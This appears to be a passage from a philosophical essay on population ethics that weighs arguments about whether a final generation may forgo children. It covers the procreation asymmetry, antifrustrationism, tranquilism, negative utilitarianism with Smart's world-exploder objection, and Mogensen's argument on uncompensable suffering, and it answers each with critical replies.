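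He compares creating people with making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you would break, but the fact that you would keep a promise is no reason to make it. A promise gives someone a claim on you, and you have reason to satisfy claims that exist, but no reason to create claims just to satisfy them. Similarly, a new person would have a claim to a good life.

Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, explains why the exact form of the condition matters. Suppose the condition is "If I create this person, then I have a reason to make her happy," but she would be in such terrible, incurable pain that nothing could make her happy. On a common view, nobody has a reason to do the impossible, so I would have no reason to make her happy, and nothing would count against creating her.

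Frick instead argues that we have reason to make a whole conditional true: "I have a reason to ensure that, if I create this person, she is happy." We succeed by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and fail only by creating someone who is not happy. If she could not be happy, the only way to succeed is not to create her. If she would be happy, both options succeed equally well, so there is no reason to prefer creating her. For the last generation, this would mean that having no children lets nobody down.

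Frick adds a principle for choosing between possible people, to explain why most of us would rather create a child who will have sixty happy years than a different child who will have twenty. He says that you have no reason to create either child, but that if you are going to create one of them, you should create the one whose claim you can satisfy better.

### Whether happiness counts after all

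*Against Conditional Beneficence* calls Frick's paper perhaps the best defence of the asymmetry but argues that it assumes what it should prove. "If I create her, she is happy" is logically equivalent to "I do not create her unhappy", so the goal is purely negative, in that it only requires avoiding a bad outcome. That suits promises, since breaking one is bad and keeping one merely avoids something bad. Applied to people, it implies that a life can be bad but at best can only avoid being bad, which seems a poor description of life in a common-sense utopia.

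Frick argues against the idea that the happiness a person would have is a reason to create her, because if she never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we could regret its absence. But if a miserable person never exists, there is also nobody for whose sake we could welcome the absence of her misery. Frick says we can still object to the world in which she exists and suffers, even though we are not in that world. *Against Conditional Beneficence* accepts this and asks why we can't equally favour a world in which someone exists and flourishes. Frick needs an answer that doesn't already assume that only misery counts, and it is hard to see what that would be.

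Other analogies might help Frick. He says it would be absurd to create people merely so that they could treat one another justly, although people who exist have reasons to be just. Aaron argues that such comparisons give no independent support to the asymmetry about happiness. One obvious difference is that a happy life is good for somebody, while a promise made only to keep it might be good for no one. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but still rate it as more plausible than earlier ones. Frick doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against people who think that happy lives make the world better.

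There is also a positive case for thinking so. You would have a reason to add wonderful things to an existing life that would otherwise be neutral. Aaron is puzzled that this reason should disappear when the wonderful things would come with a new person, and asks why one shouldn't plant a beautiful flower where there would otherwise be nothing. The asymmetry's defenders can answer, as Benatar does, that only someone who already exists would miss out. But the preference for the child with sixty happy years counts against this answer, as does McMahan's medicine case. Frick's principle can accommodate this preference, but only by treating happiness as relevant to who should exist and irrelevant to whether anyone should.

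A compromise like McMahan's, on which the reasons to create happy lives are real but weaker, would still give the last generation enough reason to have children. Frick mentions such a view but does not adopt it. Suppose one life in a thousand is miserable and the others are happy to the same degree. Misery would have to count 999 times as much as happiness for the two to balance. In Holtug's case, with billions of happy people and only a few miserable ones, the ratio would have to be far higher.

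A drawback of the compromise is that, if happy lives add value, enough lives barely worth living might outweigh a loss of welfare for people who are very well off. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and Frick keeps the asymmetry partly to avoid it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* replies that puzzles about trading quality against quantity arise even for those who deny that good lives have value.

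### Valuing humanity without counting lives

Frick doesn't want the last generation to conclude that nothing would be lost if they had no children. He argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that recognising something's value involves caring about its continued existence. This would explain why people want humanity to go on indefinitely but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at once. Similarly, someone who values a great painting wants it to survive without wanting a million copies.

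Mogensen doubts that this establishes Frick's conclusion that survival would be better, because neutral lives may cancel the value of humanity as they cancelled Afryea's gain. He also questions whether humanity deserves to be conserved. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, but only those that are valuable on the whole. Robert Nozick thought that humanity had lost its worthy status through the Holocaust and that humanity's end would no longer be a special tragedy. Common-sense utopia would remove doubts about how humanity will behave, but it couldn't change past atrocities such as the Holocaust.

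Valuing humanity also doesn't always require creating new people. Torres (2020), in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, points out that members of a "final" generation might use life-extension technology to live indefinitely. They could oppose having children and still want humanity to survive. If Holtug's last people had that technology, Frick's value would give them a reason to look after themselves rather than to have descendants.

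Finneron-Burns (2017) argues in *What's wrong with human extinction?* that the loss of civilisation is not even the right kind of reason to consider extinction wrong. She approaches the question as a contractualist, for whom an act's wrongness depends on the objections that individuals could raise to it. On her view, the only admissible objections to extinction concern the suffering or death of existing people and psychological harm to them. A last generation that freely and contentedly had no children would give nobody such an objection. But her argument is about wrongness, and the empty world could still be worse than the happy one.

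### A miserable descendant in every family

In Holtug's case, the whole generation decides together. Häyry argues in *The Unthinkable Conclusion* that a single couple would be too short-sighted if they thought the danger didn't concern them because their own children will almost certainly be fine. He imagines "Responsible Reproducers", who take every precaution and whose children have lives well worth living. But each of their family lines produces at least one person in the distant future whose life is not worth living.

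Häyry starts from Parfit's view that we can benefit people in the remote future if our choices are a necessary condition of their having lives worth living. If so, we can presumably also harm people in the remote future. In the argument that follows, it is wrong to harm people without a valid justification, and we harm people by causing them to exist with lives not worth living. By having children, we eventually cause such lives. Only greater benefits to others could justify this harm, but even they cannot, so we should not have children. Parfit never drew this conclusion, and Häyry presents the argument as a sign of how close Parfit came to antinatalism, not as a proof of antinatalism.

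The factual premise is plausible if the risk per person stays constant. Suppose each descendant independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a life not worth living. The chance that none of ten million descendants has such a life is about 1 in 22,000. But if the risk falls quickly enough from one generation to the next, a family line could go on forever and still have a good chance of never producing such a life. Häyry thinks it unrealistic to expect a world without any lives not worth living. Common-sense utopia is defined as such a world, so the argument works only against futures that fall slightly short of it.

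The weaker premise is that benefits to others can never justify the harm. Häyry describes a woman who carefully recycles an olive oil bottle, which ends up in a forest, where someone steps on the broken glass a hundred years later. He excuses her because she couldn't have foreseen it. But a company that makes millions of bottles can foresee that somebody will eventually get hurt, and over enough years one of the injuries will ruin a life. If benefits to others never justify foreseeable harm of this kind, the company must close, and so must most other industries. A defender could say that creating a miserable person is worse than exposing an existing one to danger. That would make the harm harder to justify, but it wouldn't show that benefits to others can never justify it.

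Parfit also allowed people to reject such distant causation if they use "benefit" in its ordinary sense. A couple may then be responsible for their children, and perhaps their grandchildren, but not for their later descendants.

### The risk of something terrible in an otherwise good life

Vance's *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* doesn't depend on anyone having a life not worth living. In the main example, everyone drops dead at forty until a biohacker called Barry discovers an infectious virus that will give people another eighty years on average. He releases it without asking anybody, knowing that a quarter of the world will go on to suffer or do something horrific, such as developing a debilitating disease or becoming a murderer. Most of that quarter will still be better off overall. Many readers will think Barry acts wrongly anyway, and Vance argues that parents act in the same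 way.

Vance reaches the figure of a quarter by listing dangers for a child born in the United States, including an 8.5% chance of debilitating chronic pain, a 12% chance of being raped and a 14% chance of physically abusing a partner. The full list adds up to 81.2%. Since one person can appear in several categories, Vance reduces the total to 25%. He considers this very conservative, but he doesn't calculate it from data on how much the categories overlap. He infers that parents impose a serious risk without consent, fail to make it very likely that their child will have a life worth starting, and help to create future victims.

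David DeGrazia points out that parents reasonably expose children to risks all the time, for example by letting them join the Girl Scouts. Vance answers that nobody would send a daughter to the Scouts knowing that one girl in eight would be raped there. The reply is forceful, but it depends on how common the harms are. Vance accepts that if the risks became small enough, having children could be permissible, and says working towards such a world would be much better than pursuing extinction. The argument therefore counts against having children now but not in common-sense utopia.

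Vance also has a fallback argument for the unconvinced. If it is unclear whether an action is permissible but clear that refraining is, one should refrain. A junkyard worker who thinks there is a 25% chance that a child has climbed into a car should not crush the car. This may be a good argument for an individual couple, since hardly anyone thinks that a couple must have children. It doesn't carry over to the last generation, because whether *everyone* may refrain is in dispute. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick that a universal refusal would be a terrible crime will think that caution favours having children.

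### Risking a bad future for the sake of a good one

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) assumes, in humanity's favour, that happiness counts for as much as suffering. He then asks what a cautious person should do when the future could be very good or very bad. Standard decision theory judges a choice by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Pettigrew thinks this leaves too little room for caution. For example, Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally, can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, at 50, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

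Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this. Each person has a risk function *R*, which turns probabilities into weights. The weight of an outcome is *R*(the chance of getting something at least that good) minus *R*(the chance of getting something better). If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the theory matches expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, bad outcomes get extra weight, and Sheila values the gamble at about 35 species rather than 50.

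He applies the theory to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level, and the last column gives the weights that follow from *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5:

| Future | Value | Probability | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long and happy** | 10^19 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| **Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy** | 10^13 | 99.9% | 99.85% |
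| **Extinction within a century** | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| **Long and miserable** | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | 1.5 in a billion |

The happy future is a thousand times more likely than the miserable one, yet it gets less weight. Suppose that a donation to a "Happy Future Fund" makes the happy future slightly more likely but also raises the chance of the miserable one by a third as much, because efforts to secure a long and happy future may prolong it without making it happy. By expected value, the donation is worth making. But with Pettigrew's numbers, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer doing nothing to donating, and should most prefer to support a "Quiet End Foundation" that works for a painless end to humanity.

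Pettigrew extends this to people who are not risk-averse. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and the leader must decide for everyone. Five would take the risk and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down, because when a choice could seriously harm others, the cautious among them deserve extra weight. Many future people will presumably be cautious too, so everyone who decides on their behalf should be cautious. Pettigrew hopes the argument is mistaken but hasn't identified the mistake to his satisfaction.

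The long happy future has the highest value in the table, and if the last generation knew that their descendants would live in common-sense utopia, Pettigrew's reasoning would give them no reason to have no children. The argument shows at most that a good future may not be worth the risk of a terrible one. It also depends on speculative probabilities and on the assumption that the worst future is as bad as the best one is good. Pettigrew considers the reply that art and knowledge add value to the happy future without any matching loss in the miserable one, but finds such adjustments a little ad hoc.

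Mogensen objects to extending the argument from the climbers to future people. The climbers exist whichever way the leader goes, whereas most future people exist in only some of the outcomes. If people have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist, as Bykvist holds, then the question of how good the gamble is for someone who might never exist has no answer, whether or not risk is given extra weight. Mogensen also describes a lottery in which two risk-averse people both prefer one option although the other is certain to produce more total welfare. Deferring to people's attitudes to risk may therefore be a way of respecting them rather than of making the world better. If Mogensen is right, Pettigrew's argument applies at most to people who are risk-averse themselves.

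Even for them, extinction may be less safe than it seems. Animals would remain, and another species might one day develop advanced technology and use it badly. Pettigrew expects that including animals would only add minds to both the happy and the miserable future, but Mogensen replies that it also makes the world after extinction uncertain.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can also change which option a risk-averse person prefers. Suppose someone with the risk function *R*(*p*) = *p*² can either add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of adding 1 or 4. Considered alone, the gamble is worth only 1.75 to her, so she prefers the certain 2. But suppose she thinks the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units of welfare, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Both options are now risky, and she prefers the gamble, even though her risk function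 is the same.

Mogensen applies this to a version of Pettigrew's model with somewhat different numbers. He supposes, very crudely, that there is a 60% chance that life exists only on Earth, a 20% chance that the universe contains an enormous surplus of happiness, and a 20% chance that it contains an equally large surplus of suffering. A risk-averse person should then prefer survival even if her risk function is as extreme as *R*(*p*) = *p*^21. If this reply is right, whether cautious people should want humanity to continue depends partly on how much happiness and suffering they think might exist on distant planets.

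## Fehige's empty world, where no desire is created and none is frustrated

The procreation asymmetry implies that a future is harmful only if some of the lives in it are miserable on the whole. Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) defends a similar asymmetry about single desires, which has the much harsher implication that one unfulfilled wish makes an otherwise perfect life worse than no life at all.

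### The pill and the painted tree

Suppose we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Her new desire is already satisfied, but Fehige doubts that we have done her a favour. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and he calls this view antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

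To get from Kate to the value of whole worlds, Fehige assumes that a world is good or bad solely because of the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Suppose, for simplicity, that all desires are equally strong, that each frustrated one scores −1, and that we can add up the scores. An ordinary desire theory gives each satisfied desire +1, while antifrustrationism gives it 0:

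| | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Ordinary score | Antifrustrationist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No life** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Perfect life** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Nearly perfect life** | 999 | 1 | 998 | −1 |
| **Wretched life** | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

A hundred billion nearly perfect lives score −100 billion, which is worse than an empty world. It is even worse than a world of a million people who never get anything they want, which scores only −1 billion. An antifrustrationist could avoid the second result by holding that frustrations are worse when one person has many of them. The first result is much harder to avoid, because on this view any frustration is worse than none.

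A common-sense utopia would almost certainly contain some frustrated desires. Even wonderfully happy people can lose a chess match that both players badly wanted to win. On Fehige's view, that makes such a future harmful. If its inhabitants somehow wanted only what they were going to get, the future would score 0, the same as the empty world, and would therefore be worthless. Fehige accepts that no future can be better than the empty world.

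The Pareto principle in Fehige's title comes from economics and holds that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The principle usually applies to outcomes that contain the same people, but antifrustrationism suggests a way to extend it, since someone who never exists has no frustrated desires. Antifrustrationism also allows the exact equality that caused trouble for Benatar and the defenders of neutrality, because on this view two lives without frustration are equally good even if one contains far more satisfied desires.

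This empty world never had any desires in it. Human extinction now would frustrate the many living people who want to survive or have descendants, so an antifrustrationist has some reason to want humanity to continue. But the next generation will probably want descendants too. Continuing postpones that frustration and adds all the other frustrations that come with new lives.

### Singer's ledger

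Peter Singer, whose paper on possible preferences appeared alongside Fehige's in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), had earlier compared creating a desire to taking on a debt. A new, unsatisfied desire puts a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only brings the balance back to zero. This fits Kate's case well. Once she has swallowed the pill, it is better for her if the tree is red than if it is green, just as it is better to repay a loan than to default on it, but she was no worse off before she had the wish.

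Singer used the ledger to answer the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's objection that, if satisfied preferences are what matters, killing someone would do no harm so long as a new person with equally satisfied preferences took the victim's place. On the ledger model, the new person's satisfied desires add no net value, so they cannot make up for the victim's frustrated desire to go on living.

Singer recognised that the model seems to forbid having children. Every child will have some unfulfilled desires, so on this model it would be wrong to create even a child who will be happy and get nearly everything she wants. In *Practical Ethics* he tried comparing life to a journey instead. A single setback, such as a missed train, doesn't ruin a journey. Ending a journey halfway wrecks the plans already made, but if it never begins, nobody is disappointed because nobody has made any plans.

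The comparison helps explain why killing someone is worse than not conceiving them, and it no longer implies that one frustrated desire makes a life bad. It is less clear why it should ever matter that a good journey begins. Singer later imagined two universes, one full of people with rich lives and one without any sentient beings. He thought anyone who judges the first to be better must accept that some value does not come from satisfying preferences.

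### Other ways to explain the pill

The pill may be a misleading example because a red tree is such a trivial thing to want. Introducing a friend to music she will love for the rest of her life also creates and satisfies desires, and it does seem to do her good. Fehige could answer that the friend already wanted enjoyment, company, or relief from boredom, and that the music satisfied these older desires. That is probably true of most friends. But if she was perfectly content before and the music still makes her life better, then either satisfying a new desire can be good or something other than desires matters, and Fehige has to deny both.

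Parfit's example of an addiction is more favourable to Fehige. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, though going without it would soon become painful, and you will always have plenty. If each satisfied desire counts as a benefit, the addiction improves your life every day, yet hardly anyone would welcome it.

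Less pessimistic explanations of both cases have problems of their own. On one, satisfying a desire benefits people only if they already have it. But suppose Kate's neighbour can't stop her from taking the pill tomorrow but can paint the tree today. Painting it seems to do her a favour, although she doesn't have the wish yet. Another explanation excludes desires that arise in the wrong way, for example from pills. But once Kate has the wish, it seems better for her that it comes true, wherever it came from. Antifrustrationism handles all these cases, which is a point in its favour even for people who dislike its implications.

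Parfit used the addiction to support theories that count preferences about one's life as a whole. Heathwood (2015) explains in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* that these theories can give different results from those that add up separate desires, because a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction. You would presumably rather not be an addict, however reliable the supply, so the addiction makes your life worse. The friend may well prefer a life with music in it. On this account both judgements are correct, and satisfied new desires can still be good.

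### Would the inhabitants' own preference count?

People in common-sense utopia would surely prefer their lives as a whole to never having lived. This preference takes into account the lost chess matches and everything else that went wrong, so one might think it settles whether their lives were worth starting.

An antifrustrationist will treat the wish to have lived as another of Kate's wishes. It comes into existence with the person who has it and is satisfied from the start. If nobody creates that person, nobody has a frustrated wish to have lived. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the general principle behind this reply, that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them. The principle resembles Frick's claim about promises, but it applies to every interest a person might have.

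The principle also rules out one way of justifying manipulation. A surgeon might rewire a violinist against her will so that she wants only to count blades of grass, a desire she can easily satisfy. If satisfying new desires benefits her, enough counting could make up for what the surgeon did. For an antifrustrationist, no amount of counting can compensate for her frustrated wish to be left alone. But a theory that counts preferences about whole lives can also imply that the surgeon acted wrongly, if it gives priority to what the violinist wanted before the operation.

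Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, extends the worry about manufactured preferences by imagining that someone deliberately creates a person who prefers infinite suffering to never existing. That person's approval alone surely couldn't justify creating such a life. But the inhabitants of common-sense utopia prefer lives that are also wonderful to live, and the example gives no reason to ignore their preference.

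### Tranquilism, where the defect is wanting the moment to change

Gloor defends tranquilism, a view about experience that resembles Fehige's view about preferences. It draws on Buddhism and on the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who thought a happy life aimed at an untroubled mind. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving, meaning a conscious need for something about the experience to be different. A stronger craving makes the moment worse. Since a moment without cravings can't be improved, intense bliss is no better than calm contentment. Pleasure is still extremely useful, because it drives cravings out of the mind.

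Cravings differ from the preferences that Fehige counts. People keep their preferences while asleep, but not their cravings. A craving can also stop being a problem without being satisfied. Someone at work who longs to be at the beach may become absorbed in a conversation and forget about the beach, and then nothing is wrong with the moment.

The two theories can therefore disagree about the same life. Someone who wrongly believes that their spouse is faithful has an unfulfilled desire without knowing it. Fehige counts this against the life, but Gloor need not, because the deceived spouse may feel no craving. Conversely, people who get hungry and always eat soon afterwards satisfy their desire for food, but Gloor still counts the hungry moments as bad.

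Common-sense utopia presumably contains hunger, itches and occasional boredom, so under tranquilism its inhabitants' experience would be worse than no experience at all. If they were always serene, their experience would be as good as dreamless sleep. Gloor notes that the definition of tranquilism doesn't mention unconsciousness, but thinks the view extends naturally to it. If a lack is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, there is nothing wrong with being unconscious or never existing.

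Some support for tranquilism comes from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but aren't bothered by it. If there is no reason to relieve such pain, ordinary pain may be bad because people crave for it to stop. This inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether pleasure is good.

Gloor gives another example, about pleasure. You are lying half-asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable, when you learn that you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life. You would first have to walk through the cold for a minute, and you would remember nothing the next day. Gloor thinks it perfectly fine to stay in bed unless you happen to want the pleasure. That seems right, but it doesn't prove much, because it is also perfectly fine to skip a concert you would have loved, even though going might have made for a better evening.

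### Pleasures that relieve no lack

Some pleasures don't seem to meet any need. A contented person may walk past a lilac hedge and enjoy the scent without having wanted anything a moment before. It is natural to think the scent made her walk better, but tranquilism implies that it didn't make the walk better as an experience.

Gloor discusses a similar comparison between pizza and potatoes. Most people would choose the pizza, but they judge from outside, with both meals in mind. Someone absorbed in eating potatoes, with no longing for anything else, finds nothing wrong with the meal. Gloor thinks this inside view is what matters for the value of the experience, and compares it to the thought that a happy pig is no worse off for lacking human pleasures.

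The reply assumes that if the potato eater finds no fault with the meal, no meal could be better. That doesn't follow, and a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good in itself, will reject it. Gloor concedes much of this, granting that hedonists might accept the whole account of how cravings work and still value happiness above unconsciousness, and that neuroscience alone could not settle the disagreement. Gloor also suspects that people who seldom have strong cravings will find tranquilism less appealing. If introspection varies in this way, ideal reasoners with different temperaments might well disagree too.

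Gloor suggests that the peaks of human life, such as holding one's newborn child or reuniting with a great love after years apart, get much of their appeal from their meaning within a life. On this view, if false memories and trickery had produced the same feelings, the comparison would again be like pizza and potatoes. Some people will think that even the fake reunion feels better than a plain meal. But even if Gloor is right, the reunions in common-sense utopia are real, so they have whatever value their meaning adds. Gloor intends tranquilism only as a theory of the value of experiences and leaves room for achievements and life goals to matter separately. The theory therefore makes the good future worthless or harmful only if experience is all that counts.

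### When nobody lives the wonderful life

The most common objection to both views is that they cannot explain what is lost when a wonderful life is never lived. They have a similar difficulty with death. A painless death in infancy frustrates few desires, if any, and ends in a state that tranquilism treats as flawless, yet most people think it deprives the child of something enormously valuable.

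Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, since we no longer exist when it comes. Critics answer that death can be bad because it deprives people of good experiences. Gloor points out that this answer assumes good experiences are better than the mere absence of craving. Without that assumption, Epicurus's position is consistent, not confused. But someone who finds an infant's death terrible *for the infant* has a reason to keep the assumption.

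Marc Larock takes a view at the other extreme from Fehige's. According to antinatalism.info's *Possible preferences and the harm of existence*, he thinks that people are harmed both when an existing preference is frustrated and when they miss out on a new satisfied one. An endless series of new satisfied preferences would then be best for everybody, and death is an infinite harm because it cuts the series short. So rejecting Fehige's premise can still lead to a bleak conclusion, but Larock reaches his because he treats every missing good as a harm. One can believe that another century of happiness would be good for someone without believing that a person who dies after a long and splendid life has suffered an infinite misfortune.

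Gloor accepts that an empty world is in a sense better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer, judged by the experiences in each. But Gloor allows other considerations to override this ranking, including the goals of people who already exist. An antifrustrationist can likewise count the wishes of living people who want humanity to continue. Such goals and wishes may be strong reasons to bring about a good future, but these reasons come from the people who want it, not from the happiness of those who would live in it. If everyone alive stopped wanting descendants, the reasons would disappear, however happy the descendants would have been.

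## The world-exploder and suffering that no happiness can make up for

On Fehige's view, even a lost chess match counts against the good future. A more common worry is that people in that future will suffer. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Taken literally, this is negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes only by how little suffering they contain.

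R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart considered this plainly wicked, but the theory would count the "benevolent world-exploder" as a saviour. It would also favour ordinary murder, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

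Popper had two other principles, which Smart shortened to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and blowing up the world presumably violates both. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were blown up. Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned the negative utilitarian reading of his remarks. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought the reading uncharitable in *Negative utilitarianism*.

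### What the objection proves

Smart's example combines a ranking of two worlds with mass killing, and much of the horror comes from the killing. Even if the empty world is better, only a consequentialist, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome, has to approve of the killing.

Negative utilitarianism ranks common-sense utopia below an empty world, because the utopia contains very little suffering but the empty world contains none. Even a single stubbed toe would be enough to make the utopia worse. The theory therefore judges the good future harmful even if it could end without anyone being wronged. People who find this incredible have a reason to reject the theory that doesn't depend on the wrongness of murder.

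Smart first describes the weapon as killing only humans, which leaves a problem for the argument. Negative utilitarians count all suffering, and without people there might be more room for wild animals, which would go on starving and eating one another with nobody left to help them. Mogensen concludes that Smart should have considered the end of every being with welfare. Smart came close to this when he called the world-exploder the saviour "of the animals too". The problem could be greater in common-sense utopia, where human care may be what keeps the animals from suffering. If so, a negative utilitarian would want the humans to stay for as long as there are animals.

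Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, which subtracts total suffering from total happiness. Suppose a paradise with no suffering has a total welfare of 1,000, and someone can painlessly kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose total will be 1,001. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that doing so is right. Knutsson finds this worse than what the world-exploder does. Killing to prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, while killing to make room for happier beings seems much harder to excuse.

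An ordinary utilitarian can say that nobody will ever be in a position to replace everyone like this. But a negative utilitarian can similarly say that nobody will ever be in a position to end all suffering, since life might evolve again after the explosion, or other civilisations might spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. Knutsson thinks neither defence is clearly stronger, and his reply seems to succeed against utilitarian critics.

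Knutsson's argument does less to defend the negative utilitarian's view of the good future. The ordinary utilitarian would destroy a paradise only to replace it with a better one, and still ranks the first paradise far above an empty world. He deliberately focuses on killing and mostly sets aside whether negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight.

He briefly explains that he gives happiness no weight because he thinks no experience is better than neutral, a position close to tranquilism. When he examines his own supposed high points, such as major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief. He suspects that people who report positive experiences classify experiences differently than he does, and he doesn't claim that they have misremembered them. He is unsure what more anyone could say to settle the disagreement. By contrast, *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) bases negative utilitarianism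 on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### From a stubbed toe to a tortured life

A theory that would give up a utopia to prevent someone from spending an entire life in agony is harder to dismiss confidently than one that would give it up to prevent a stubbed toe. Perhaps happiness can make up for most suffering, but the very worst is *uncompensable*, meaning that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it.

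In *The weight of suffering* (2022; published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024), Mogensen starts from five premises that many people would accept individually and derives the conclusion that no amount of happiness can make up for certain suffering. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, but asks what we would have to give up to avoid it. His argument compares tortured lives, which are extremely far below the zero level, with what he calls "lousy" lives, which are almost but not quite worth living.

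Three of the premises concern the structure of comparisons between populations:

- Completeness: for any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same extra people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.

The other two are about good and bad lives. The philosopher Tim Mulgan imagined ten billion people living long lives of unbroken agony. According to the *Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, a large enough population of lousy lives would be worse. Mulgan found that at least as hard to believe as Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen's torture premise is the opposite claim, that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.

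His remaining premise is a balancing principle. However many happy people you add to a world, the addition makes things worse if it also includes enough lives not worth living, even if those lives are only lousy. The idea is that no lives are so valuable that we should accept an unlimited number of people living badly for their sake.

The derivation has two stages, and the first reduces the number of victims to one. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives, but that a single tortured life is at least as good as a million lousy ones. By separability, two tortured lives are then at least as good as one tortured life plus a million lousy ones, which are at least as good as two million lousy lives. If we keep replacing tortured lives in this way, ten billion of them are at least as good as ten million billion lousy ones, which contradicts the torture premise.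 The same contradiction follows if we replace a million with any other number, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

By the balancing principle, adding enough lousy lives, perhaps a quadrillion, to a future with a trillion flourishing people would make it worse than no future. Replacing all those lousy lives with one tortured life would make it worse still, as the first stage showed. A future with a trillion flourishing people and one tortured person is therefore worse than no future. The same reasoning applies to a trillion trillion flourishing people, however blissful they are.

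### How deep the suffering has to be

This verdict does not apply to common-sense utopia as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it, because everyone in it is wonderfully happy. But if a rare, incurable disease kept a few people in agony from birth to death, Mogensen's premises would imply that this otherwise excellent future was harmful.

The argument is about whole lives, so an hour of agony in an otherwise happy life would not be enough. For the torture premise to be true, these lives must contain suffering so deep that some number of them would be worse than any number of lousy lives. The clearest candidate is a long life of nothing but agony. Requiring even deeper suffering makes the premise easier to believe but the verdict less likely to apply. Mogensen points out that the threshold for welfare could be so low that we may reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever live a life that bad.

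That doubt is hard to maintain about a very large future. If a hundred billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a century, and civilisation lasts a million years, there will be a million billion lives. Even if each person's risk of a tortured life is only one in a trillion, we should expect about a thousand of them. It isn't clear how someone who thinks no happiness can make up for such suffering should treat very small risks of it. Michael Huemer argues that theories that give one thing absolute priority over another become absurd when applied to risk. Mogensen sets this problem aside because the torture premise already gives tortured lives such a priority.

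Some people think they can see directly that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a splendid city depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens come to terms with this, but a few leave and never return. Jamie Mayerfeld takes our reaction to a similar case in William James as evidence that bliss can't compensate for such misery.

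Mogensen thinks we sympathise with the people who leave because the city wrongs the child and they refuse to be complicit. They can hardly be trying to improve the outcome, since the child goes on suffering. He also changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but the effort to rescue her would end that happiness. He then no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her to suffer.

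In *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with how bad suffering can get. It also suspects that the revised story appeals to our attachment to what already exists, because the rescue would destroy a city. It would be fairer to ask whether we should create the city and the child together when nobody yet exists. That is closer to the question about the good future, since almost everyone in that future is still unborn. I expect fewer people to share Mogensen's reaction to that version.

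### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest way out is to give up the torture premise and accept that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. The total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, implies this. Suppose a tortured life has a welfare of −1,000,000 and a lousy life has −1. Ten billion tortured lives then add up to −10^16, so more than 10^16 lousy lives would be worse.

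By the same arithmetic, the good future is still worth having. If a flourishing life has a welfare of +100, a trillion of them add up to 10^14. It would take a hundred million tortured lives to cancel that out, so a few victims make such a future only slightly less good.

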